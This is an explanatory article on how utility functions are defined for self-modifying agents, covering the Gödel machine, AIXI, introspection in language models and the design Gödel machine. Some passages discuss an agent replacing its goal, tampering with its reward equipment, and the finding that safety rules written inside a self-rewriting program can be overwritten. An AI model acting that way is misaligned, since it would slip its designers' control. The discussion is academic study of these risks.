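# Utility functions for self-improving agents, defined over concepts and requirements

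## Background: self-modifying agents, utility functions, concepts and requirements

A self-improving agent is a program that acts in an environment and can rewrite its own code, including the code it uses to learn and to judge results. Part of an ordinary learning program is fixed. A chess program may adjust thousands of numbers as it plays, but the procedure that adjusts them stays as the programmers wrote it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, wanted to remove the fixed part, because as long as the learning procedure can't change, humans have to invent every better one and prove that it is better. His Gödel machine is a design for a program that would do this work itself, rewriting its code only after proving that the rewrite raises its utility.

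A program that can rewrite any part of itself needs a standard for telling improvements from mistakes. Speed alone is not enough, because a program that deletes nearly all of its code will run very fast. The usual choice is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or course of events. The agent tries to make this number as large as possible, so a rewrite counts as an improvement if the agent can expect a higher number with it than without it. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what the number should measure.

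### Actions, observations and rewards

Sutton and Barto (2018) describe the basic setting in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent picks an action, and the environment responds with a new situation and a numerical reward.

One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its base to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and a person has to rescue it. The robot's goal is to maximise its total reward over time rather than the next reward, because searching on a low battery may bring in a can now but lead to a rescue soon afterwards. Sutton and Barto use the term "reward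 hypothesis" for the claim that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of such a signal. Several designs for self-modifying agents do not rely on that claim.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a looser version of the loop that suits agents with a partial view of their surroundings. After each action the agent receives a percept, which in the reward-driven case consists of an observation (the camera image with something can-shaped in it) and a reward (the 1). The history is all the actions and percepts so far. The agent's policy is a function from the history to the next action, and its belief is a function from the history and an action to probabilities for the next percept.

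Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore usually belong to the environment, and so does the computation of its reward, even if it happens on a chip inside the robot. They place this computation outside the agent because the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The agent may still know exactly how the reward is computed and find the task hard, just as people who understand a Rubik's cube may fail to solve it. This convention is harmless for an ordinary learner, but it is a substantial assumption for a program that can rewrite all of its own code, since the program may be able to change the code that computes its reward or utility.

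### Utility and conditional expectation

Reward is a special case of utility. Everitt and colleagues define a utility function as one that assigns each history a number between 0 and 1, and they recover ordinary reinforcement learning by setting that number equal to the latest reward. A utility function can also depend on the agent's actions and observations, so two histories with identical rewards can have different utilities.

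To score a whole future, they add up the numbers step by step and shrink the later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 counts as 1 at the first step, 0.9 at the second and 0.81 at the third. A smaller γ makes the agent give less weight to later utility.

The agent doesn't know which result an action will have, so the usual score for an action is its expected value, the average value of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. If an action's result has a value of 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, its expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

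A conditional expectation is the same kind of average, taken given something the agent knows or supposes, which is written after a vertical bar. Suppose the payment of 10 is behind a door, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to the door being open. Then E[payment | try the door] = 8. If the agent then sees a guard lock the door, E[payment | try the door, door locked] = 0. Only the condition has changed, since the action and the utility function are the same. An agent considering a rewrite compares two conditional expectations, one if it makes the rewrite and one if it stays as it is.

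The designer can choose whether an agent maximises its expected payment. Between a certain 7 and the gamble, which is worth 8 on average, an agent that maximises expected payment takes the gamble, while one that maximises its worst-case payment takes the 7. Schmidhuber allows either, as long as the designer can write the utility function formally.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but burdened with the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and being dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of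 the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, never changes which choice is better.

A program that edits itself could rewrite its utility function without changing its ranking of outcomes and still change what it does whenever it is unsure which outcome an action will lead to.

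### Learning and self-modification

Self-modification is a change an agent makes to its own program, including its learning method or its utility function. Learning can change an agent's beliefs and behaviour without changing its program. For example, a robot that has searched an office for a month may have learned that cans pile up near the kitchen and changed its behaviour as a result, while still running the same program as on the first day. The robot would modify itself if it replaced the routine it uses to learn from its searches, or if it changed its utility function to count bottles instead of cans.

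In Q-learning, a common method, the agent estimates the long-run reward for each action in each state and corrects these estimates as it goes. What it does in a given state can therefore change over time, but Everitt and colleagues don't class this as self-modification. In their sense, a policy takes in the whole history, and a Q-learner follows a single such policy throughout because, leaving aside random exploration, the same history would produce the same estimates and the same next action.

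In Everitt and colleagues' model of self-modification, each action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. If the agent selects the current one again, nothing is modified. A new utility function changes behaviour indirectly, because the later agent chooses its actions to suit the new goal. Self-modification doesn't have to be deliberate. Their examples include a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its software and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer.

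Schmidhuber distinguishes self-modification from ordinary learning in different terms. He calls the set of a learner's modifiable components its "policy", and whatever modifies them the learning algorithm. The policy is self-modifying when it includes modifiable components of the learning algorithm itself. For Schmidhuber, a Q-learner's estimates are part of its policy, so the policy changes all the time, whereas for Everitt and colleagues it never changes. Both treat a Q-learner with a fixed correction rule as an ordinary learner.

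The distinction is somewhat less sharp than either definition implies. An observer could describe a self-rewriting program's entire history, including its rewrites, as one fixed function from its inputs to its actions in the world. The useful difference is that a self-modifying agent, unlike an ordinary learner, chooses its successor, and to choose well it must evaluate the candidates.

### Concepts, requirements, verification and validation

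Specifying the goal of a program that designs things is harder than counting cans, and the vocabulary for it comes from engineering. *Can Machines Design?* (Hein and Condat, 2018) proposes the design Gödel machine, a variant of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine that generates designs, called concepts, and scores them against requirements. The paper's examples of concepts are paintings, poems, cars and spacecraft. A concept of a car is a description held inside the program, such as a set of components and how they fit together, whether or not the car has been built.

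A requirement is a condition that the concept should meet. Engineers use the word for a statement that expresses a need and its constraints, which is close to the wording of the international standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2023). Hein and Condat give the example of a limit on fuel use, where a car that uses less than 3 litres per 100 kilometres should bring more reward than one that uses 10. (They print the unit as litres per kilometre, presumably by mistake.) In ordinary engineering the need comes from a customer, who can usually explain it, but the requirements in Hein and Condat's machine can be its own expectations of what the environment will reward, and these may be wrong.

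Verification checks that a design meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that those requirements were the right ones. People outside engineering tend to treat the two terms as synonyms. NASA's *Product Validation*, part of the agency's guidance for engineers, describes the contrast as whether "the product was done right" versus whether "the right product was done".

A concept for a car that uses 2.8 litres per 100 kilometres passes verification against the 3-litre limit, and the program can establish this by calculation. But the car may still sell badly if the buyers have children and luggage and the designers saved fuel by making it tiny. The requirement would then have left out something the buyers needed, even though the design met it. Only the buyers' response could reveal this, because it can't be calculated from the fuel limit. According to NASA, systems sometimes complete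 verification and then fail validation, and the remedy may involve revisiting the requirements as well as the design.

Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), presenting to systems engineers, apply the term "validation" to both requirements and products. They validate a requirement by checking whether it properly represents what the customer needs, and a product by having typical operators use it in a typical setting to see whether it satisfies the customer. Hein and Condat mean the check on requirements, though for their machine the evidence comes from how the environment rewards the design. That evidence is ambiguous because a disappointing reward may result from a bad requirement, a design flaw that no requirement covered, or bad luck.

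### What a utility function can be attached to

Imagine a program that designs cars and may rewrite itself. Its makers have at least five options for what its utility function should score.

- The reward signal: utility is the total payment the program expects to receive.
- Concepts paired with requirements: utility is the payment the program expects given this car and this fuel limit, and it can revise the limit when the payments disappoint.
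- A learned world model, meaning the program's own account of how its environment works, including the parts it cannot observe: utility might be the fuel that cars save according to that account, an approach that goes back to Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011).
- An unknown goal: the program starts out unsure what it should maximise and treats payments as evidence about it, a form of the value learning that Everitt and colleagues trace to a 2011 proposal by Dewey.
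- A test score: utility is the result on some fixed trial, such as fuel used on a test track, and the program keeps a change to itself if the measured result improves.

If a program could not modify its own code and could always predict its market, the five might well agree on which car to build. Self-modification leads to three disputes among them.

A self-modifying agent's utility function is part of its code, so an agent that can rewrite all of its code could replace a demanding goal with an easy one. Proposals for such agents differ on whether the agent would have any reason to do this.

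Another concerns what the goal means after the agent's concepts change. A utility function that scores cars and fuel presupposes an ontology, a set of things and states the agent uses to describe the world. If the agent improves its world model, the new model may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "car", and then it is unclear what the old function should score.

The last question is whether a proof can certify a rewrite. Before the Gödel machine switches to a new program, it must prove that switching yields more utility than continuing with the current one. The new program may contain a different proof searcher, different axioms or a different utility function. Researchers disagree about how much a program can prove about such a successor and whether measured results are an acceptable substitute for proof.

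## Expected reward as utility, changed only by proof: the Gödel machine

The simplest of the five options is to define utility as expected reward, which is the usual choice for Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. This is an ordinary goal, but the machine may rewrite it, like any other part of its code, if it can prove that the change will increase expected reward.

### The utility function

The machine runs on a computer that performs one elementary operation per cycle, from cycle 1 until its life ends at cycle T. Everything in its memory at a given moment, programs and data alike, makes up its state s, a string of zeros and ones. Env is the state of everything outside the machine. Schmidhuber's typical utility function is

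u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Each r is the reward the machine receives as input in one cycle. The variable "time" is the current cycle, which the machine reads from a clock in its memory, so the sum covers only future rewards. E is the conditional expectation of this sum, given the current state of the machine and its environment. Its weights come from μ, a probability distribution over the environment's possible responses.

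The state s includes the machine's own code, so the utility u depends on which program the machine is running. The same formula can therefore score a rewrite of that code as well as an action in the world.

The machine may not know T in advance, and its actions may change T. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that burns at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden fuel depots. Its lifetime ends when its tank runs dry, when it falls off a cliff, or after 100 years at the latest. Its reward is proportional to its lifetime, so maximising expected reward also maximises expected lifetime.

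The designers may not know μ either. They encode what they do know in M, the set of distributions that μ might be. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability, and the designers know only that this probability is between 0.6 and 0.9. M then contains one distribution for each value in that range, and the expected reward of 100 presses is between 60 and 90. The machine can prove that 100 presses are better than an alternative with an expected reward of 50, since this is true for every member of M. It can't prove that they are better than an alternative with an expected reward of 70 unless a further axiom assigns probabilities to the members of M. With a larger M, the designers assume less about the world and are more likely to include the true distribution, but the machine can prove less.

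Expected total reward is only the default. Schmidhuber also allows reward per unit of time, for example.

### When the expectation exists

The average that defines u may not exist, but it does if the machine's life is finite and its rewards are bounded. If 1,000 cycles remain and every reward lies between −1 and 1, the sum lies between −1,000 and 1,000, and so does its average.

Without such bounds, tiny probabilities of enormous rewards can make the expected reward infinite. Suppose environment number n has probability 1/2ⁿ and gives a total reward of 2ⁿ. Each environment then adds 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected reward, and there are infinitely many environments, so the sum is infinite. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that a similar problem is unavoidable for an agent that has an unbounded utility function and gives every computable environment a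 positive probability.

De Blanc's proof relies on a function that grows too fast for any program to compute. If all programs are numbered, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. B(n) exceeds every computable function for infinitely many n. If utility has no upper limit, and a program can find histories with ever higher utility, then for each n some computable environment gives a utility of at least B(n). The probability of that environment can't always shrink fast enough to compensate, because de Blanc assumes that the agent's probabilities have a computable lower bound. Infinitely many environments therefore add at least 1 each to the expected utility, which makes it infinite or undefined. This happens for every policy, so the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies.

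The simplest remedy, de Blanc suggests, may be a bounded utility function. Another is to leave some computable environments out of consideration.

Schmidhuber lets M contain every computable distribution. If the axioms also combined these into one prior and put no limit on T, even a reward of at most 1 per cycle could add up to any amount, and the problem could return. A discount factor would prevent this. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, for example, the total can't exceed 10. Schmidhuber's formula has no discount factor, so it relies on a cap on the machine's lifetime.

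### Six kinds of axiom and a search for proofs

The machine's first program, p(1), has two parts that share the computer's time. The problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing method, such as Q-learning. The proof searcher uses six kinds of axiom to look for proofs that a rewrite of p would be useful.

- Hardware axioms describe how memory changes from one cycle to the next. For example, the pointer to the next instruction goes up by 1 unless a certain bit calls for a jump.
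- Reward axioms fix what inputs are worth and what operations and actions cost. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- Environment axioms limit how the world can respond to the machine's outputs. They define M, which may be very broad or may contain a single, fully predictable environment.
- Uncertainty and string-manipulation axioms supply arithmetic, probability theory and the rules for handling strings of symbols. With them the machine can derive, for instance, that a certain input will appear within 15,597 cycles with probability above 0.998.
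- Initial-state axioms describe the memory at cycle 1, including p(1) itself.
- Utility axioms define u.

Programmers have long known how to write programs that print their own code, so p(1) can contain a full description of itself.

The searcher tests programs that generate proofs, rather than listing proofs in order of length, because a short program can generate a very long proof. Schmidhuber calls these programs proof techniques. A proof technique can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as appending an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines. None of these instructions can add a line that doesn't follow, so the machine never has to check a finished proof for errors.

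Another instruction reads part of the memory and adds its contents to the proof as a time-stamped theorem. This lets proofs include observations of the environment. The machine can also run a subroutine and record the output instead of deducing it, which is sometimes quicker.

Each proof technique gets search time in proportion to a probability fixed in advance, and longer techniques usually have lower probabilities. If the right technique has a probability of 1/1,000 and needs a million steps, the search takes roughly a billion steps. Schmidhuber proves that the search is slower than the right technique by at most a constant factor, however hard the problem. But if each extra bit halves the probability, the factor for a technique 1,000 bits long is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹.

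### The target theorem

A proof technique also writes a candidate rewrite, called switchprog, which is a program that replaces some or all of p when it runs. A single bit, switchbit, starts at 0 and controls whether this happens. The target theorem is a formula about a moment t₁ slightly in the future:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The symbol ⊕ means "with this change made". The left side is the utility of the machine's state at t₁ with switchbit set to 1, so that switchprog takes over. The right side is the utility of the same state with switchbit set to 0, so that p continues. Each side is a conditional expectation. Both have a definite value even though the real machine will set the bit only one way, because the formula applies u to two copies of the state that differ only in that bit.

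The delay until t₁ leaves time for checking. When a proof ends in a formula of this form, the instruction check() confirms that t₁ is still far enough in the future, sets switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and transfers control to switchprog. Nothing else can start switchprog. Switchprog can then overwrite everything except the parts of memory reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the inputs.

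The machine can prove that the left side is larger without calculating either side. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines and takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime to carry out. The faster searcher can do the same work sooner, so the proof may be easy.

### A worked example

Suppose a machine has 1,000 cycles left. It earns 1 unit of reward for every 10 cycles it spends acting, but proof search takes half its cycles. A candidate rewrite would take 100 cycles to carry out and then free every remaining cycle for acting.

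| Course of events | Reward before the rewrite | Reward after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch now | 0 | 900/10 = 90 | 90 |
| Never switch | 500/10 = 50 | none | 50 |
| Find the same rewrite 200 cycles later | 100/10 = 10 | 700/10 = 70 | 80 |

Switching now is worth 90 and never switching is worth 50, but leaving switchbit at 0 doesn't rule out switching later. The old program keeps running, including its proof searcher, which may still find a rewrite. If it would find the same rewrite 200 cycles later, waiting is worth 80. The right side of the target theorem is therefore 80, and the theorem still holds, since 90 is greater than 80.

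Suppose instead that 200 cycles later the searcher would find a better rewrite, one that also takes 100 cycles but then earns 1 reward for every 5 cycles of acting. Waiting would be worth 10 + 700/5 = 150. A machine that only compared 90 with 50 would switch at once, give up proof search, and never discover the better program. But because 90 is less than 150, the target theorem is false. A Gödel machine with true axioms can't prove it and so keeps searching.

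To prove a target theorem, then, the machine needs some upper limit on the value of whatever its own searcher might find. Sometimes this is easy. Suppose the axioms imply that no program can earn more than 1 reward per 10 cycles and that no rewrite takes fewer than 100 cycles. If the machine waits w cycles and then switches, it earns at most

w/20 + (900 − w)/10 = 90 − w/20

so each cycle of delay costs a twentieth of a reward, and it should switch now. In an environment where later discoveries might be worth almost anything, the machine may have no such limit to work with. A rewrite that keeps the proof searcher is easier to justify in this respect, because the new program can still make those discoveries.

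Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine rewrites itself once it proves that the change won't lower expected reward. The two versions differ if only 200 cycles remain. Switching now yields (200 − 100)/10 = 10, and never switching also yields 100/10 = 10, so only the relaxed version permits the rewrite.

Schmidhuber applies the relaxed version to an agent that finds its fridge empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that it should change its evening plans and set off, settling the route on the way. He argues that small rewrites like this are often easier to justify than total ones, and this one postpones less urgent decisions.

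### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's main result is based on the comparison with waiting. If the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, then whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, running the present switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. This holds for any utility function that the designers can write formally.

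The proof compares the machine's two choices at t₁, which are to run the present switchprog or keep searching. Searching further covers every switchprog that the searcher might produce later, even if there are infinitely many. If waiting for one of them were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it. For the relaxed version, "higher than" becomes "at least as high as".

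Schmidhuber (2009) argues in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* that u already takes in the effects of all the later rewrites that the first one makes possible. This is his reply to a common worry that only the first rewrite gets this scrutiny, and that nothing seems to stop later ones from doing damage if the first replaces the proof searcher. A rewrite that installed a reckless successor would score badly because of the successor's later actions. Because one comparison covers every level, he also sees no need for a second program to improve the improver and a third to improve the second.

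In the theorem, "globally optimal" means only that a rewrite is better than what this particular machine would otherwise have gone on to do, not that it is the best possible program. If the searcher would find little of value later, the machine gains little by waiting, so a mediocre rewrite can pass.

The proof's guarantee also depends on how accurately the axioms describe the world, because consistent axioms can be false. If the environment axioms imply that a lever will deliver reward forever when in fact it will break tomorrow, the machine can validly prove that it should give up everything else and press the lever.

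The machine's proof system can also become inconsistent. Observations enter proofs as theorems, and in standard logic an observation that contradicted an axiom would make every formula provable, including every target theorem. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions, because an event given a probability of 0.001 can happen without contradicting the axiom.

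### Changing the goal

The utility axioms are part of p, so switchprog can overwrite them too. Schmidhuber lets the machine replace its utility function only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one. This is the same condition as the target theorem, since both sides of that theorem's inequality use the present u.

People have asked Schmidhuber whether the machine could adopt a bogus utility function that promises huge rewards. In the worked example, such a rewrite might install a function that assigns a million to every cycle whatever happens. The new program would then have no reason to act, and if it did nothing, it would earn no reward from the environment. Under the old function, the rewrite is worth 0 and carrying on is worth at least 50, so the target theorem is false and the machine keeps its goal.

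The machine can still change its goal. Suppose that u takes a long time to evaluate and that a simpler function would always lead to the same actions. Switching would save computing time and earn more reward by the old standard, and the machine could switch once it had proved this. The 2009 paper applies the same rule to the axioms, which the machine may change if it can prove from the old ones that the change is useful. For example, it might add theorems it has already derived as axioms, so that it needn't derive them again.

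The rule can also lead the machine to stop improving itself. Schmidhuber describes environments where the machine gets the most reward by becoming simpler, such as one where the task is to repeat a single rewarding action forever, as fast as possible. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The rewrite in the worked example similarly leaves no cycles for proof search.

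Schmidhuber calls these environments uninteresting, and in many others he expects the machine to speed up its proof searcher rather than delete it. But they show that u gives no value to intelligence or the ability to improve, except as a means to reward. Deleting the searcher is also risky, because if the axioms are wrong and the rewarding action stops producing reward, the machine may have no way to find a better one.

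The rule protects u exactly as the designers wrote it. If the machine could raise its reward by tampering with the equipment that delivers it, the extra reward would count toward u like any other, and the machine wouldn't need to alter its goal. Schmidhuber builds the protection into the target theorem. Later researchers have studied formally which agents would keep their goals without such a rule.

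### What the machine cannot prove

In 1931 Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. These may include some target theorems. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine must pass over any improvement that its axioms are too weak to justify. Schmidhuber concedes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves a target theorem. It would then never change its initial program. A real machine must also pass over any improvement whose proof is too long for its time or memory.

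Rice's theorem raises a related difficulty. No program can correctly decide whether any given program's input-output behaviour has a certain property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Earning more reward than the present program does is roughly such a property. Schmidhuber acknowledges that, in the extreme case, this could mean that only trivial improvements are provable.

He replies that the machine ignores rewrites whose value it can't decide, since it needs a proof only for the rewrite it makes. He adds that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a machine with a limited life meets a limited number of events. These replies hold up, because neither theorem stops the machine from finding some useful proofs.

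Schmidhuber also argues, less convincingly, that people could do little with an unprovable improvement either. Engineers regularly adopt changes that they can't prove useful but that tests suggest will help. Schmidhuber's own earlier success-story algorithm kept self-changes based on measured reward. A machine that requires proof may reject most of the good rewrites it finds. How many it would accept depends on how much computation it takes to find proofs and, because of Löb's theorem, on how far it can trust a successor that reasons the way it does.

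The machine also gains no new computing power by rewriting itself. In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber explains that any ordinary computer can become a Gödel machine by loading the right software, and that it stays within the limits Gödel found.

### Comparison with AIXI

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, also maximises expected reward, so it can have the same goal as the Gödel machine. It combines a class of environments, such as all the computable ones, into one weighted mixture, and at each step it picks the action that begins the best plan according to that mixture. Doing this exactly generally requires unlimited computation at every step, but AIXI has strong guarantees. For example, no other policy does at least as well in every environment in the class and better in at least one.

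Hutter's AIXI(t,l) is a version of AIXI with limited computation time and program length. Like the Gödel machine, it relies on proof. Before acting, it examines every proof up to a fixed length and keeps the programs of at most l bits and t steps per cycle that provably never overestimate their own expected reward. In each cycle it runs all of these programs, up to 2ˡ of them (about 10³⁰ for l = 100), and takes the action given by the one with the highest estimate.

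In *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, Schmidhuber says the main difference between a Gödel machine and Hutter's AIXI(t,l) is that AIXI(t,l) has a fixed proof searcher. AIXI(t,l) can never speed up this searcher, so it is always slowed by factors that he estimates are typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine can replace its own searcher if it proves that doing so would increase its expected utility. It can also maximise something other than expected reward.

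AIXI(t,l) can serve as the Gödel machine's first problem solver until the machine proves that something else is better. Schmidhuber imagines an environment in which the best policy is to press a lever over and over. With suitable axioms, the machine could quickly prove that it should break off AIXI(t,l)'s long preparations, which bring no reward, and start pressing the lever.

This advantage depends on finding the proof. The Gödel machine's first searcher has huge constant factors of its own, like the 10³⁰¹ above, until a first rewrite removes them. Schmidhuber shows that nothing in principle prevents such a rewrite, but he gives no general bound on how long the machine would take to find one.

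### Introspection in language models

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Zhang, Yuan and Zhang connect the Gödel machine with the current interest in self-improving language models. They define introspection as a program's ability to simulate its own operation, and they argue that lasting self-improvement without human help requires it. The definition concerns what a program can compute, not consciousness.

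Their construction starts from Kleene's second recursion theorem, which guarantees that programs with access to their own source code exist. They build a program that reads its own code, simulates it for at most T steps (T is a time limit here, not a lifetime), evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of itself. The new version then does the same.

Zhang and colleagues turn this program into a Gödel machine by replacing two of its parts. The evaluator becomes a checker that accepts a rewrite only with a valid proof of the target theorem, and the modifier becomes Schmidhuber's proof searcher. They prove that the resulting program and the Gödel machine make the same rewrites in the same order and behave identically in between, so the Global Optimality Theorem applies to both. The guarantee comes from the proof checker. It does not cover a program that only simulates a candidate for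 T steps, because the simulation gives no information about what the candidate does afterwards.

They also prove that a program of their kind can reach any source code through some series of self-modifications, and they conclude that no safety rule written inside the program has a structural guarantee. To be unbreakable, a rule must be enforced from outside, by hardware or an institution that the program can't overwrite. This conflicts less with Schmidhuber's rule about goals than it seems to, because their proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change. It shows which programs are reachable, but a Gödel machine would still reject any step for which it had no proof. The result does show that Schmidhuber's protection of u lasts only as long as the machine's proofs are right about the world, since the axioms and the checker sit in the same rewritable memory as everything else.

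Zhang and colleagues reviewed published experiments on language models and found only partial and unreliable self-knowledge, which they call quasi-introspection. They don't claim that existing models meet their definition. In one of the experiments, a 2025 study by Binder and colleagues, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, but Song and colleagues found no such advantage in a study of 21 models the same year. Some agents built on language models do rewrite their own code, but typically only the code around the model. They accept rewrites because of benchmark scores or other measurements rather than proofs, so the optimality theorem doesn't cover them.

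## Utility over concepts and requirements: the design Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's utility function counts only reward, regardless of what earned it. The makers of a car-designing program might prefer a function that refers to the cars and to what buyers need from them, and Hein and Condat's design Gödel machine has such a function. The machine also needs a procedure for coming up with cars, which Hein and Condat took from research on computational creativity, the study of programs whose behaviour people would call creative in a human.

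### Exploratory and transformational creativity

Margaret Boden, an early researcher in this field, described creative work as a search through a conceptual space, a set of possibilities that obey certain rules. In exploratory creativity, the creator finds something new within the space. In transformational creativity, the creator changes the rules, which allows possibilities that the old rules excluded. Wiggins (2006) put this description into mathematical form in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*.

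His framework begins with a universe U that contains every possible concept, finished or unfinished, along with an empty concept to start from. Three sets of rules then apply:

- R determines which concepts belong to the conceptual space. For someone who harmonises hymn tunes in the style of Bach, R consists of the rules of Bach's harmony.
- T is the creator's search technique, which determines what to try next.
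- E determines which concepts have value.

The rules are sentences in a language L, and two interpreters apply them. The first applies a set of rules to a concept and returns a number from 0 to 1. A concept belongs to the space if it scores at least 0.5 under R. The second interpreter takes the concepts the creator has so far, applies R, T and E, and returns the concepts to work on next. Running it repeatedly from the empty concept produces every concept the creator can reach. U, L, the two interpreters and the three sets of rules make up an exploratory creative system.

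Wiggins separates R from T, which Boden had not done, because two people can work in the same style with very different techniques. An expert organist can harmonise a tune in Bach's style at first sight, while a beginner who follows the same R struggles. Some concepts may also satisfy R but be unreachable for a creator because no series of steps in T leads to them. The creator can reach them by changing T alone, so Wiggins counts a change to T as a second kind of transformation.

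Boden's favourite example of changing R is Kekulé's discovery that benzene is a ring. Chemists had worked with chains of carbon atoms, and Kekulé allowed rings as well. In Wiggins's terms, R changed but E did not, because the test was still whether a proposed structure explained the chemical data.

Wiggins's main result is that transformational creativity is exploratory creativity one level up. Since the rules are sentences in L, a second system can treat L as its universe and search it for better rules. The second system needs its own three sets of rules and a meta-language for describing sentences of L. Its evaluation rules accept a new R and T if the change makes available at least one new concept that the old E rates as valuable. Wiggins offers this as a minimal condition. It is weak, because a change that adds one good design meets it even if a hundred others become unreachable.

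The old E therefore judges every change to R and T, but Wiggins leaves how E should change to future work. He does describe a case where E might need to change, conceptual uninspiration, in which nothing in the conceptual space has any value. This would happen to a car program if its R allowed only petrol engines and its E valued only cars without exhaust fumes. The program could change R to admit electric motors or change E to value some petrol cars, and Wiggins calls the choice an open question.

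Later work has tended to keep the standard of value fixed. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (2024), which connects this framework with reward-based decision-making, treats a transformation as valuable if it admits new concepts that score highly under a fixed evaluation function. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) applies transformational creativity to language models. A model rewrites some of the assumptions behind a problem and then looks for a solution under the new ones, but the task's requirements stay the same. In the design Gödel machine, both the evaluation function and the requirements can change.

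### Two creative systems in one machine

Hein and Condat turn the Gödel machine's problem solver into an exploratory creative system and its proof searcher into a transformational one. They define each system as a 7-tuple, an ordered list of seven items, and the items in one list correspond to those in the other.

| Role | Problem solver (exploratory) | Proof searcher (transformational) |
|---|---|---|
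| What the system searches | U, all possible concepts | L, the language of the design rules |
| Language it uses | L, the design language | L_meta, a language for proofs about rules and programs |
| First interpreter | Applies R to U to get the permissible concepts | Does the same job for sentences of L |
| Second interpreter | Turns present concepts into new ones | Turns present design rules and procedures into new ones |
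| Rules | R, what counts as a sound design | R_meta, the syntax and rules of the meta-language |
| Search procedure | π_env, sequences of design actions | π_proof, strategies for finding proofs |
| Evaluation | u, the utility function | u_meta, the meta-utility function |

Hein and Condat sketch a version of the machine for designing complex hardware and software. Its R contains formal definitions of things like components and interfaces, and knowledge about particular kinds of product, such as that a car has a motor and wheels. A design sequence in π_env combines four kinds of action. Composition joins components into a larger system, refinement adds detail or splits a component into parts, abstraction leaves details out, and verification checks the result against requirements.

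To design a car, the machine might start from the empty concept, compose a body, an engine and wheels, and refine the engine into cylinders and a fuel pump. It could then leave out everything that doesn't affect fuel use, calculate the fuel use of what remains, and compare the result with the limit. The environment that responds to the design can be a computer simulation or a real-world test of a prototype.

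The transformational system takes a pair (R₁, π₁) and generates another pair (R₂, π₂). It might change R to admit electric motors, much as Kekulé admitted rings. Or it might leave R alone and change π_env so that the machine estimates fuel use before it designs the interior, which would save effort on cars that would fail anyway. The second change would not meet Wiggins's minimal condition if the machine could already reach the same designs. It can still be worthwhile for a Gödel machine, because the machine's lifetime is limited and faster design leaves more time for earning reward.

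The transformational system can also modify itself, including its proof strategies and its meta-utility function. To make this easier, Hein and Condat show that the definition of a system that they apply to designs also fits the machine. Under that definition, a system uses its input and present state at each time step to produce an output and a new state. If a slight loss of generality is acceptable, the machine could therefore apply refinement, abstraction and verification to a description of itself, as it would to one of a car.

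### The meta-utility function

The function u scores designs by the reward they should bring, and u_meta scores changes to the machine. By default, u_meta returns 1 if the target theorem holds, meaning that switching now yields more utility than carrying on, and 0 if it doesn't. The machine adopts (R₂, π₂) in place of (R₁, π₁) once it proves that

u_meta((R₂, π₂), e₁) > u_meta((R₁, π₁), e₁)

where e₁ is the state of the environment. With the default function, this can only mean 1 > 0. The existing rules score 0 because they can't be strictly better than themselves, so the new ones must score 1. In its default form, then, u_meta repeats Schmidhuber's test in Wiggins's notation. It also can't rank two rewrites that both pass, since a rewrite that raises expected reward by 0.01 scores the same as one that doubles it.

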